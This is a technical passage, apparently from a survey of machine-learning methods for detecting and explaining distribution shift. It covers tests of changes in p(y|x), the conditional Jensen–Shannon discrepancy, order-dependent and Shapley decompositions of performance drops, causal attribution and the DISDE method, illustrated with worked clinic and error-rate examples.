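The difficulty with p(y|x) extends beyond DetectShift. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2024) proves that if x is continuous and a test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below α for every possible distribution, its power can't exceed α against any alternative. Roughly, this is because the labels in both datasets could always have come from the same p(y|x), if it is irregular enough. A useful test must therefore assume something, for example that p(y|x) is smooth or that the analyst can estimate the density ratio of the inputs accurately.

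Tests based on that ratio weight the examples from one dataset so that their inputs resemble the other's, then run an ordinary two-sample test on x and y together. In one simulation by Lee and colleagues with a sample size of 2,000, a weighted MMD test detected a change in the average outcome in every trial when the two input distributions were close, but in only 9% of trials when they were far apart. On superconductor data with 81 features, where the researchers had made sure p(y|x) was the same in both samples, several tests raised too many false alarms when the ratio came from logistic regression. Estimating the ratio with a more flexible method largely fixed this.

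*Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (Zhu and Zhao, 2026) found a worse failure in an older test from *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020). With 100 inputs and 2,000 examples in each sample, a version that used logistic regression raised a false alarm 47% of the time in one setting, compared with 5% in the same setting with five inputs.

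Their own test trains one model to predict which dataset an example came from, and another to predict the direction in which random noise must move to become a realistic outcome for a given x. If p(y|x) is the same in both datasets, the product of the two models' errors averages zero everywhere. The test stays approximately valid when both models are imperfect, as long as the product of their errors shrinks fast enough. Its false-alarm rate was between 5.2% and 6.4% in all six settings. It was not always the most powerful test. With 100 inputs and three outcomes, it detected a doubling of the outcomes' standard deviation 57% of the time, while a rival test detected it every time.

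### Two classifiers and the CJSD

Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, measures the size of the change in p(y|x) with the conditional Jensen–Shannon discrepancy (CJSD). Let Z mark which dataset an example came from, with equal numbers from each. The information that an example carries about Z splits exactly into two parts:

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y|X)

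I(Z; X) measures how much information the inputs give about Z, and the CJSD, I(Z; Y|X), measures how much the label adds once the inputs are known. To estimate the CJSD, the analyst trains one domain classifier on x and another on both x and y, computes each one's cross-entropy on held-out data, and subtracts the second value from the first. Cross-entropy is the average negative log probability that a classifier gives to the right answer. Under pure covariate shift the label adds nothing, so the CJSD is zero. If the inputs have the same distribution in both datasets and determine the labels, the CJSD divided by ln 2 is the share of examples whose correct label has changed.

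Imperfect classifiers bias the estimate. If ε₁ is the excess cross-entropy of the classifier on x over the best possible, and ε₂ is the same for the classifier on x and y, then apart from sampling noise

estimated CJSD = true CJSD + ε₁ − ε₂

A poor classifier on x inflates the estimate, because the label can supply information in x that the classifier failed to use. Oda built an example where only the spread of the inputs changed. A linear classifier couldn't use the spread, but the label was related to it, so the estimate was 0.024 when the true value was 0. With a more flexible classifier, the estimate fell to −0.003. A poor classifier on x and y lowers the estimate and can hide a real change.

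The CJSD cannot exceed ln 2 − I(Z; X), and inputs that occur in only one dataset contribute nothing to it. A low value therefore means little when the two sets of inputs are easy to tell apart.

A common alternative is to train a model on each dataset and test it on the other. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026), a software library for health data, automates this across time periods and hospitals. The results show where a model loses accuracy, but not why. In Oda's simulation of pure covariate shift, a score based on this kind of cross-testing rose from 0.001 to 0.346 as the two datasets' inputs moved apart, because each model had to extrapolate. The CJSD stayed within 0.002 of zero.

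On 202 constructed pairs of datasets, the CJSD separated concept shift from covariate shift perfectly. A nearest-neighbour estimate of the same quantity did too, but it became unreliable at 64 dimensions. On INSECTS, a data stream with documented changes, I(Z; X) was 0.26 to 0.31 and the CJSD was 0.13 to 0.24, so both the inputs and p(y|x) had changed each time.

Oda describes the CJSD as a measure of change in the mechanism that links inputs to outputs. This description fits when inputs cause the label, but it can fail when the label causes the inputs, as in the clinic example. With the flag as the input, the CJSD is 0.007 if the scanner is at fault. It is higher, at 0.016, if the disease has spread, even though this is a pure label shift, in which the disease affects scans exactly as before.

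### What unlabelled data can refute

All these tests of p(y|x) need target labels, though the labelled target sample can be much smaller than the source sample. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) concludes that neither covariate shift nor label shift can be verified without target labels. But unlabelled target data can refute pure label shift, because under label shift the target input distribution must be a mixture of the source classes' input distributions.

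*Adversarial Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Conditional and Label Shift* (2021) estimates the class shares by finding the mixture of source class averages closest to the target average. The same fit can also test for pure label shift, which is ruled out if the best mixture differs from the target average by more than sampling error.

The check is stricter when it uses more of x. Any flag rate from 10% to 90% is compatible with label shift, including the clinic's 34%. Suppose the model also sorts its flags into medium and high risk. The first two rows below show the old rates for each class, and the other two describe all patients now, assuming most of the scanner's new false alarms are medium risk.

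| | Not flagged | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy patients, before | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Ill patients, before | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| All patients, disease spread | 66% | 14.6% | 19.4% |
| All patients, new scanner | 66% | 26.2% | 7.8% |

Under label shift, a flag rate of 34% requires a prevalence of 30%, which implies 97 high-risk flags among 500 patients. The new scanner would produce only about 39, so it would fail this check. A different scanner that added medium and high flags in the right proportions would pass, so passing does not confirm label shift. Covariate shift has no equivalent check, however many features the analyst examines.

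### Whether stable performance means a stable p(y|x)

Teams that have labels often track only the model's performance and take a steady score as a sign that p(y|x) has not changed. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) used steady performance as one of two arguments that a public transaction dataset had covariate shift but no concept shift. A fraud classifier trained on the earliest 60% of the data showed no significant drop in AUC in four later windows of 59,054 transactions each. Ozechi acknowledges that stable performance alone does not rule out concept shift.

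The AUC is particularly weak evidence, because it depends only on how scores are distributed within each class. Pure label shift changes p(y|x) wherever the inputs don't determine the class, but the AUC stays the same. The fraud rate in these windows ranged from 3.13% to 4.32%. If label shift alone caused that difference, a transaction with a 10% risk of fraud at the lower rate would have a 13.4% risk at the higher one. Accuracy can mislead in the same way, as it does for the clinic's model if the disease has spread.

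Ozechi's other evidence came from a domain classifier that distinguished the training period from each later window with 68% to 70% accuracy. Adding the fraud label as an input made no significant difference. This comparison tests directly for a change in p(y|x), but accuracy is an insensitive measure when so few transactions are fraudulent. Even between the windows with the highest and lowest fraud rates, a classifier given only the label could reach at most 50.6% accuracy, 0.6 percentage points above chance. An improvement of that size would be hard to distinguish from the average changes of −0.2 to +0.5 percentage points that Ozechi found in shuffled data.

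Meanwhile, an anomaly detector trained without labels got much worse at finding fraud. Its area under the precision–recall curve fell by 46% between the first and last windows, while the fraud rate fell by only 13%. Ozechi attributes the decline to the change in inputs, but fraud could also have come to look more like ordinary transactions, and the two tests were too weak to rule that out. A more direct check would group transactions by the classifier's predicted risk and compare each group's fraud rate across windows. Confidence intervals would show how large a change could have gone undetected.

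## Splitting a performance drop by order and by causal mechanism

A large change in p(y|x) can contribute little to a model's loss of accuracy. In the clinic example, the spread of the disease produces the largest KL divergence of the three explanations, but it is the only one that does not reduce accuracy.

A divergence measures how much two distributions differ, but not how much that difference affects a model's performance. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use a linear model to separate the two. In their setting, suppose the true slope between x and y falls from 1 to 0.8, and the model uses a slope of 0.9. The model's slope is off by 0.1 both before and after, so the change adds nothing to its squared error. A fall to 0.9 would have reduced the error. An analyst explaining a performance drop therefore has to measure each shift's contribution in units of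 the model's loss.

### The two-part identity

Let R_P(x) be the model's conditional risk, its expected loss at input x, when the source relationship p(y|x) holds, and let R_Q(x) be the same for the target. The change in overall risk is

∫ q(x) R_Q(x) dx − ∫ p(x) R_P(x) dx

Adding and subtracting ∫ q(x) R_P(x) dx splits this into an input part and a conditional part:

∫ [q(x) − p(x)] R_P(x) dx + ∫ q(x) [R_Q(x) − R_P(x)] dx

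Labour economists have used this kind of accounting since 1973, when Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a version for wage gaps. The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition fits a linear regression to each of two groups, then splits the gap in average wages into an "explained" part, due to differences in characteristics such as education, and an "unexplained" part, due to differences in what people with the same characteristics earn. For a deployed model, the loss replaces the wage, and source and target are the two groups.

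Suppose a model receives two types of input, and type A is harder than type B.

| | Type A | Type B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of source inputs | 20% | 80% | |
| Source error rate | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Share of target inputs | 50% | 50% | |
| Target error rate | 50% | 5% | 27.5% |

The error has risen by 17.5 percentage points, from 10% to 27.5%. If the inputs change first, the error rises to 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%, and the change in error rates then adds 10 points. If the error rates change first, the error rises to 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%, and the change in inputs then adds 13.5 points.

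| Order | Input part | Conditional part |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs first | 7.5 points | 10 points |
| Conditional first | 13.5 points | 4 points |

The splits from the two orders differ by 6 points. The share of type A has grown by 30 points and its error rate by 20 points, and 0.3 × 20 = 6. These 6 points arise only when both changes are present, so they count toward whichever change comes second.

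Both splits are correct, but they are useful for different questions. If the new errors come from a fault that staff can repair, restoring the old error rates for today's inputs would reduce overall error by 10 points. Restoring the old mix of inputs at today's error rates would reduce it by 13.5 points. These reductions add up to 23.5 points, more than the whole rise in error, because both include the 6 points that arise only when the error rates and the input mix change together.

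### When the order reverses the conclusion

Economists call this dependence the index number problem and have known of it since Oaxaca's original paper. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) asked whether it can change the conclusion as well as the numbers. They compared hospital deaths among men and women in intensive care, using heart rate, temperature and other information from admission. They ran the decomposition on 139 subsets of the patients with five kinds of model, and counted the subsets in which the explained or unexplained part changed sign when they switched the reference group.

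| Model | Subsets with a sign change | Significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 27 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 29 | 2 |
| Neural network | 62 | 17 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 62 | 10 |
| TabPFN (a pretrained transformer) | 76 | 19 |

These counts need some discounting because a sign change is classed as significant even if only one of the two estimates differs clearly from zero, and because 100 of the 139 subsets are random samples of the same patients. But the results show that reversals occur in real data and that flexible models don't prevent them.

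Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, one of the significant cases, men's mortality was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. The men's condition at admission accounted for 2.1 points of this gap when women were the reference group, but −0.7 points, not clearly different from zero, when men were. The sign changed because measurements such as a faster heart rate were associated with higher mortality in women and lower mortality in men.

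Quintero and colleagues also proved that reversals can happen even with unlimited data. If every combination of regression coefficients within a range is equally likely, half of them reverse the explained part. Real coefficients are not spread so evenly, and reversals were rare in their analysis of US labour data. They advise analysts to always report both directions, which takes little extra work and would suit model monitoring equally well.

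In the worked example, the input part has the same sign in either order because type A is harder both before and after the shift. If the two error rates instead swap, so that the target has 5% errors on type A and 30% on type B, the overall error rises from 10% to 17.5%. Changing the inputs first attributes all 7.5 points to the inputs and none to the conditional. Changing the conditional first attributes an increase of 15 points to the conditional and a decrease of 7.5 points to the inputs.

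### Shapley values and their axioms

One answer to order dependence is to average over all the orders. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game, does this for any number of players. If v(T) is the value that a coalition T produces, player j receives

φⱼ = Σ_T [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T)]

where n is the number of players and the sum runs over all coalitions without j. In the worked example the players are the two changes, and v is the rise in error that a set of changes produces on its own. The inputs receive (7.5 + 13.5)/2 = 10.5 points and the conditional (10 + 4)/2 = 7, so each gets half of the disputed 6.

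Researchers usually defend this choice by its axioms. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition of the others receive equal shares.
- Additivity: if the value is a sum of two quantities, each player's share is the sum of the shares for those quantities.

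Like the Shapley value, a fixed order satisfies efficiency, the null player axiom and additivity. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives an example with three features in which the Shapley value assigns a third to each, while a fixed order assigns everything to the last. The case for averaging over orders therefore depends on symmetry, which is reasonable when the analyst has no grounds for preferring one order, but knowing which change staff can reverse provides such grounds.

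*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites game theorists who call additivity "mathematically convenient" and harder to justify than the other axioms, because the sum of two games often means little. Additivity is easier to defend when the game measures a loss, because the shares for false positives and for false negatives should add up to the shares for all errors.

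A Shapley value can differ from what a repair would achieve, even though it satisfies the axioms. In the worked example, the repairs gain 10 and 13.5 points, and neither figure matches the Shapley value for the corresponding change. Averaging can also hide an effect whose direction depends on the order. When the error rates swap, the change in inputs moves the error by 7.5 points in either order but in opposite directions, so the inputs receive (7.5 − 7.5)/2 = 0. Quintero and colleagues object to Shapley averaging for this reason.

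### Causal mechanisms as the players

"The inputs changed" is often too vague to act on when a model uses dozens of variables. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, used a causal graph to divide the change more finely. The graph writes the joint distribution as a product of mechanisms, one for each variable given its direct causes:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = Πⱼ p(xⱼ | causes of xⱼ)

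The causal method assumes that each mechanism can change without altering the others. The analyst can then form a mixed distribution for any set T of mechanisms, using the new version of every mechanism in T and the old version of the rest.

The order in which mechanisms are changed does not matter when explaining the change in the joint distribution, because the KL divergence is a sum with one term per mechanism. This follows from the same identity that splits KL(X, Y) into KL(X) and KL(Y|X). Order does matter when explaining a change in one variable, such as a shift in its mean, so Budhathoki and colleagues treat the mechanisms as players and compute their Shapley values.

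In simulations with two to five variables and linear relationships, their estimates were close to the truth when they fitted the mechanisms with linear regression. When they used boosted trees, the error grew with the size of the shift. They then used US census data from 1994 to examine why more men than women earned over $50,000. In their graph, education affects occupation, and both affect income. They attributed nearly all of the difference to occupation given education, and almost none to education or to income given education and occupation.

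*Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) applied the same graph to hourly wages in 2015 and got a different attribution. Women earned $7.91 an hour less on average. Differences in education slightly narrowed the gap, differences in occupation widened it by a little more, and most of the gap came from differences in pay between men and women with the same education and occupation. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different outcomes, years and estimation methods, but they show that sharing a graph does not guarantee similar attributions.

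Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026), some of whom developed the 2021 method, criticize its averaging in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*. They consider a shop whose revenue is price times units sold, where price also affects units sold. They argue that price must then come first, and that a Shapley value averages over orders that the causal structure rules out. In their simulations, a fixed causal order came closer to the true contributions than averaging did.

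This argument seems too strong because the mechanisms for price and sales can change in either order, even though price comes before sales in the causal graph. For example, customers may lose interest in a product months before the shop changes its price. Zhou and colleagues also defined the true contribution as the one that the causal order gives, so the Shapley value necessarily differed from it whenever both mechanisms changed. They accept that no unique answer exists when the causes are independent.

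A fixed order at least requires estimating fewer mixed distributions. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues calculate that their number grows in proportion to the number of variables for a fixed order, but doubles with each added variable for Shapley values.

### From changed distributions to changed performance

Zhang and colleagues kept the mechanisms as players but made the value of a coalition the change in the model's average loss. They estimate it in four steps:

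1. Choose a coalition of mechanisms to move to their target versions while the rest keep their source versions.
2. For each mechanism in the coalition, train one domain classifier on the variable's direct causes and another on the causes and the variable together. The odds that an example comes from the target according to the second classifier, divided by the odds according to the first, estimate the mechanism's density ratio.
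3. Multiply these ratios to get a weight for each source example, average the weighted losses, and subtract the unweighted source loss.
4. Repeat this for every coalition and compute the Shapley values.

In the worked example, the ratio for the inputs is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for type A and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for type B. The weighted source error is 0.2 × 2.5 × 30% + 0.8 × 0.625 × 5% = 17.5%, which is the error after changing the inputs first. With n mechanisms, there are 2ⁿ coalitions, but the method requires training at most 2n classifiers. Leest and colleagues point out that it also needs labelled data from both environments and a known causal graph.

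Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on shifts they had created. One test used handwritten digits whose colour was a misleading clue to the label. When the link between colour and label changed, the method attributed an ordinary network's entire drop in performance to that mechanism. A second network, trained to perform well on every group of images, did not rely on colour, and the method attributed almost no drop to the same change. In artificial images of faces, they altered between one and six mechanisms at random, then picked the same number with the largest attributions. In runs where accuracy changed by at least one percentage point, these included 72% to 100% of the altered mechanisms on average.

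In a more practical case, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care. They used data from hospitals in the US Midwest, removing many older patients to create a known shift, and then applied the model to hospitals in the South, where they assumed that only 250 cases were available. The model's Brier score rose by 0.0366 in the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of that, or 29.5%, to age. When they added data on older Midwestern patients and retrained the model, the performance drop between regions shrank by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the few Southern cases or on both regions together.

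The attribution pointed to a useful repair, which is encouraging. But the researchers had introduced the age shift themselves, and nobody knows the correct attribution for the other 70% of the loss. The two percentages also measure different things, because the attribution holds the model fixed, while the repair replaced the model.

### What a wrong graph does

A wrong causal graph can give the right total change in error but a misleading split. Suppose the disease has spread at the clinic, so that only p(y) has changed. In the correct graph, the disease causes the appearance of the scan, and both mechanisms contribute zero to the change in error because the model is wrong for 10% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. An analyst who drew the arrow from scan to disease, with the flag as the only input, would find that the change in the inputs raised the error by 5.2 points and the change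 in p(y|x) lowered it by 5.2 points.

Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of error in a simulation where only p(y|x) had changed. When they reversed the arrow in the causal graph, the method gave non-zero attributions to both p(y) and p(x|y). They also tried using each variable's marginal distribution as a player, which requires no causal graph. The results on the coloured digits were meaningless, and in a synthetic dataset the method attributed to a feature much of the effect of a change in the variables that cause it.

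Budhathoki and colleagues left open the effect of a wrong graph, which Zhou and colleagues tested with simulated sales data. When they reversed the arrows, the 2021 method blamed variables whose mechanisms had not changed. The method also failed when they left out the arrows between causes, and a statistical check meant to catch wrong graphs did not reject that graph. The check could not reject the reversed graph either, because that graph connected every pair of variables and so implied no independence to test.

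Data alone generally cannot determine the direction of an arrow in a causal graph, so the graph must come partly from subject knowledge. Other methods don't need a full graph, but Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026) note in *ShapShift* that some of them give only a coarse split.

### Poor overlap and small samples

Suppose the target is unchanged but the source contains no inputs of type A, so its error rate is 5%. Changing the inputs first requires the source error rate on type A, which was never observed. That rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the input part could be anywhere from −2.5 to 47.5 points. Changing the conditional first attributes 22.5 points to the inputs and none to the conditional, but a Shapley value needs both orders, so it can't be computed here. Comparing error rates only on inputs that the two datasets share avoids the problem, but gives yet another split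 of the original example.

Zhang and colleagues also studied tissue images from the five Camelyon17 hospitals. They attributed most of the lost accuracy to the change in p(x) and little to the change in p(y|x). This is plausible, since pathologists label the images by looking at them. But overlap is probably poor, because different scanners make the hospitals' images easy to tell apart. Many target images may therefore have no similar source images to reweight.

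The estimates can be very noisy even with good overlap. Zhang and colleagues ran a simulation with a single input, in which the correct attribution to p(y|x) was 0.169. With boosted trees as domain classifiers, the typical error was about 0.17 with 5,000 examples, about as large as the attribution itself. It fell to about 0.12 with 10,000 examples and 0.04 with 50,000. The 29.5% figure for age was estimated from far fewer target cases, so it may be much less precise than it looks.

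Quintas-Martinez and colleagues reduce this error by combining weights with a regression. To estimate the risk with target inputs and the source relationship, the analyst fits a model g(x) of the source loss and computes

average of g(x) over target inputs + average of w(x) [ℓ(x, y) − g(x)] over source examples

The result is correct if either g or the weights w are correct. In the worked example, suppose that g estimates the source error rate on type A as 20% instead of the correct 30%. The first term is then 12.5%. The second term adds 0.2 × 2.5 × 10 = 5 points, giving the correct answer of 17.5%. With more variables, each mechanism needs either a correct regression or correct weights. The method requires overlap and an ordering of the variables in which causes come before effects, but not the full causal graph.

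*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) tried the weighting method on a small dataset of brain scans from 53 patients with multiple sclerosis at four centres. Seven annotators outlined the lesions. Performance was measured by the Dice score, the overlap between predicted and annotated lesions. The table gives the average attribution and its spread, in percent.

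| Main change | Attributed to annotation | Attributed to image acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Different annotator | 7.4 ± 8.9 | 1.6 ± 7.1 |
| Different centre | 2.6 ± 5.8 | 6.5 ± 9.1 |

On average, the method gave more weight to the mechanism the researchers had meant to change. But the spread exceeds the average in every cell, so in a single comparison the method could easily have given more weight to the wrong mechanism. Gordaliza and colleagues suggest that the smaller attributions reflect real differences, for example if annotators worked on different sets of cases, but with 53 patients, estimation error could also explain them.

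## Decomposing a drop without a causal graph

Causal attribution needs a causal graph, and its density ratios become unreliable when source and target inputs barely overlap. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) proposed distribution shift decomposition (DISDE), a coarser method that needs no graph. It compares the source and target relationships between inputs and outcome only on inputs that occur in both datasets.

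### A shared distribution of inputs

An analyst can estimate the conditional risk R_P(x) only where the source has data, and R_Q(x) only where the target has data. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution S, with density

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

This density is high where both p and q are high, and zero where either is zero. Write E_P, E_S and E_Q for averages over inputs from the source, the shared distribution and the target. The change in overall risk is then a sum of three terms:

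E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

Each term suggests its own remedy:

- The familiar-input term, E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], is large when the target has more of the inputs on which the model already did badly in the source. Reweighting the source data may be enough.
- The conditional term, E_S[R_Q − R_P], is large when the model does worse on the same inputs than it used to. The developer may need new labels from the target, or a feature that the model lacks.
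- The new-input term, E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], is large when the model does badly on inputs that are common in the target but rare or absent in the source. The developer can collect and label more of them.

In the previous section's example, type A makes up 20% of source inputs and 50% of target inputs, and overall error rises from 10% to 27.5%. For type A, pq/(p + q) is 0.2 × 0.5/0.7 = 0.143, and for type B it is 0.8 × 0.5/1.3 = 0.308. Type A therefore makes up 31.7% of the shared distribution.

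| Inputs | Share of type A | Error rates | Overall error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 20% | source | 10% | |
| Shared | 31.7% | source | 12.9% | 2.9 points |
| Shared | 31.7% | target | 19.3% | 6.3 points |
| Target | 50% | target | 27.5% | 8.2 points |

The conditional term of 6.3 points lies between the 4 and 10 points that the two fixed orders gave. With DISDE, the analyst has to choose a shared distribution instead of an order. Cai and colleagues mention two alternatives. One makes s(x) proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x), which gives a conditional term of 5.7 points. The other uses p(x) + q(x) but drops any input whose smaller density is less than a fraction ε of the larger. With ε = 0.3 the term is 7 points, and with ε = 0.5 it is zero, because type A no longer counts as shared. Cai and colleagues found that the choice made little difference to the qualitative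 conclusions in their own data.

The boundary between the terms is also somewhat arbitrary. Type A's growth accounts for the entire new-input term of 8.2 points, even though type A is not new in this example. About 3.7 of those points arise only because type A's error rate also rose.

To estimate the terms, the analyst needs labelled examples from both datasets and a domain classifier trained on the inputs:

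1. Let π(x) be the classifier's probability that an input comes from the target.
2. If the samples are equally large, weight each source example by π(x) and each target example by 1 − π(x).
3. The weighted average loss on source examples estimates E_S[R_P], and the weighted average on target examples estimates E_S[R_Q].
4. Subtract each average risk from the next.

If a share α of the pooled examples comes from the target, both weights must also be divided by (1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x)).

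In the example, π is 0.714 for type A and 0.385 for type B. The weighted source error is then (0.2 × 0.714 × 30% + 0.8 × 0.385 × 5%) / (0.2 × 0.714 + 0.8 × 0.385) = 12.9%. Unlike q(x)/p(x), these weights cannot grow without limit. Resampling the data gives a standard error for each term. The method works only for performance measures that average a loss over examples, which excludes the F1 score.

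### When the inputs barely overlap

If the source has no inputs of type A, DISDE still gives a definite answer, because the shared distribution contains only type B. The familiar-input and conditional terms are zero, and the new-input term is 22.5 points. But the result doesn't show whether the model would always have done badly on type A or does badly now because the relationship has changed.

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this gap also affects some earlier bounds on target error. These bounds depend on p(y|x) at inputs that the source may never contain, which makes them loose and impossible to estimate.

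Chen and Xia instead use entropic optimal transport to match source inputs with nearby target inputs, then average the distance between p(y|x) at each source input and q(y|x) at its match. This measure is defined even when the two sets of inputs do not overlap, and they use it to bound the target error. However, it can be positive even when p(y|x) and q(y|x) are the same. Suppose risk rises with age in the same way at two clinics, but every patient at the second clinic is ten years older. The method matches each patient at the first clinic with an older, higher-risk patient at the second, and counts the difference in risk as concept shift.

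If DISDE's domain classifier separates the datasets correctly and with high confidence, the datasets share few inputs, so the weighted averages depend on a handful of examples and have high variance. Cai and colleagues advise leaving out any feature that merely identifies the dataset, since it would remove all overlap. They also recommend checking that the classifier is calibrated and that its average predicted probability matches the target's share of the data.

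A weak domain classifier causes a different error. If it gives every input a probability of one half, all the weights are equal, and DISDE attributes the entire drop to the conditional term. *ODD* (2025), which estimates performance on a target, also uses a domain classifier's probabilities to judge overlap. *ODD* cautions that these probabilities do not guarantee a good measure, because they depend on how well the classifier fits and which representation it uses. Estimating the two densities directly would be more reliable in principle, but it is hard in high dimensions.

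### Predicting employment in another state

Cai and colleagues trained a random forest on 2018 census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person was employed. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. The researchers had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. People with the same recorded features therefore had different chances of employment in the two states, which is a concept shift.

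They also created two shifts in age by training one model only on people aged 25 or under and another on data that over-represented this group. They then tested how well both models predicted employment in the general population. The table gives the terms in percentage points of accuracy lost, with standard errors of up to about one point.

| Training data | Familiar inputs | Conditional | New inputs | Repair | Target accuracy |
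|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, no education | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education | 61% to 70% |
| Only people up to 25 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Add data on all ages | 66% to 73% |
| Too many people up to 25 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight | 69% to 80% |

DISDE found the right type of shift each time, and each repair helped. But the size of a term was a poor guide to how much a repair would gain. Adding education gained 9 points, more than the whole conditional term. Adding data on all ages gained only 7, although the new-input term was 17.2. In the last row, the largest term would suggest collecting new data. Cai and colleagues reweighted instead, because the data already covered all ages and the familiar-input term was larger than before. This gained 11 points, more than the whole drop.

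Reweighting probably helped so much because the model was very simple. Its trees made at most two successive splits, too few to fit every age group well. Shimodaira's result for correctly specified models suggests that a more flexible model would have gained less.

The second row has a different explanation. Most people up to 25 are still in school, so their employment status is easy to predict. Some of the accuracy is lost on older adults because their status is harder to predict, and no training data could recover that part. Similarly, if 30% of outcomes for type A are due to chance, reweighting cannot bring its error below 30%, however large the familiar-input term is.

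Cai and colleagues also decompose regret to separate hard inputs from a bad model. Regret is the model's loss minus that of a reference model trained on the population being evaluated. In their example, a model trained on everyone was less accurate on people aged about 18 to 25 than on either the group up to 25 or all adults. They had expected this because some people of that age are in school and others work. Regret allows for such differences, but it requires enough labelled target data to train a good reference model.

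### Conditioning on features or labels

DISDE can replace x with any variable z computed from the input and label. The input terms then measure changes in p(z), and the conditional term measures how the loss has changed among examples with the same z.

Cai and colleagues used this decomposition to study the domain adversarial neural network (DANN), a domain adaptation method that was no more accurate than ordinary training on the later WILDS satellite images. DANN trains on labelled source images and unlabelled target images, and learns features that predict the label but make it hard to tell which period an image comes from. The terms below are in percentage points of accuracy lost, with each network's own features as z.

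| | Familiar features | Conditional | New features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| DANN | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 7.0 |

DANN reduced the loss from changed features, as intended, but the same features were now associated with different outcomes. The standard error of the conditional terms was only 0.4 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

This result is partly arithmetic, because if the features had exactly the same distribution in both periods, the two input terms would be zero and the whole drop would fall in the conditional term. Matching the features can also create a conditional shift. If p(z) and p(y|z) both stayed the same, the class frequencies would too, so when the frequencies have changed, matching p(z) forces p(y|z) to change. The table therefore shows that DANN succeeded in matching the feature distributions, but that this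 was the wrong aim for these images. It does not show that the relationship between the images themselves and their labels changed by 5.3 points.

When z is the label, DISDE diagnoses label shift. The input terms indicate whether the target has more of the classes the model does badly on, and the conditional term indicates whether the model does worse within each class. The clinic example shows how much the choice of z matters. All figures are changes in the error rate, in percentage points.

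| Cause | Conditioned on | Familiar | Conditional | New | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease spread | flag | 3.1 | −4.6 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Disease spread | diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New scanner | flag | 3.1 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 16 |
| New scanner | diagnosis | 0 | 16.0 | 0 | 16 |
| Referrals changed | flag | 3.1 | 0 | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| Referrals changed | diagnosis | 0 | 8.6 | −0.8 | 7.8 |

If the scanner caused the drop, conditioning on the flag attributes about 10 of the 16 points to a change in inputs, which might lead staff to try reweighting old cases. Conditioning on the diagnosis correctly attributes all 16 points to a change in how patients with the same diagnosis appear to the model. If referrals have changed instead, conditioning on the flag is the better choice. An analyst who doesn't know the cause can compute both versions from the same labelled data, though neither identifies the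 cause by itself.

### Contributions of individual variables

DISDE does not identify which features to investigate. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2024) divides the drop further without a full causal graph. The analyst splits the features into baseline variables w, such as age and sex, and other features z. The joint distribution then factors as p(w) p(z|w) p(y|w, z), and the method replaces these three factors in that order to get three overall contributions to the drop.

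It next divides the contributions of p(z|w) and p(y|w, z) among the individual variables in z. For a set of variables s, it asks how well a shift in those variables alone would reproduce the full change in loss. For the outcome part, the score is

v(s) = 1 − E[(Δ_s − Δ)²] / E[Δ²]

Here Δ is the change in expected loss for people with given features when p(y|w, z) changes from source to target, and Δ_s is the change when that distribution shifts only with respect to the variables in s. Shapley values then convert the scores of different sets into a contribution for each variable.

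These contributions are shares of the variation in Δ between people, not percentage points of lost accuracy. Suppose the error rises by 10 points for half the people and falls by 10 points for the other half. The average error does not change, but a variable that separates the two halves could still have a contribution of 1.

The method needs assumptions in place of the graph. To shift only s in the inputs, it treats the remaining features as effects of s. To shift only s in the outcome, it updates the old predicted risk using s and the baseline variables. It cannot split up the contribution of the baseline variables. It also needs overlapping inputs and enough labelled data to estimate several regressions and density ratios. In simulations, the coverage of its 90% confidence intervals approached 90% as samples grew to 16,000, while the coverage of intervals from simpler estimates did not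 reach 90%.

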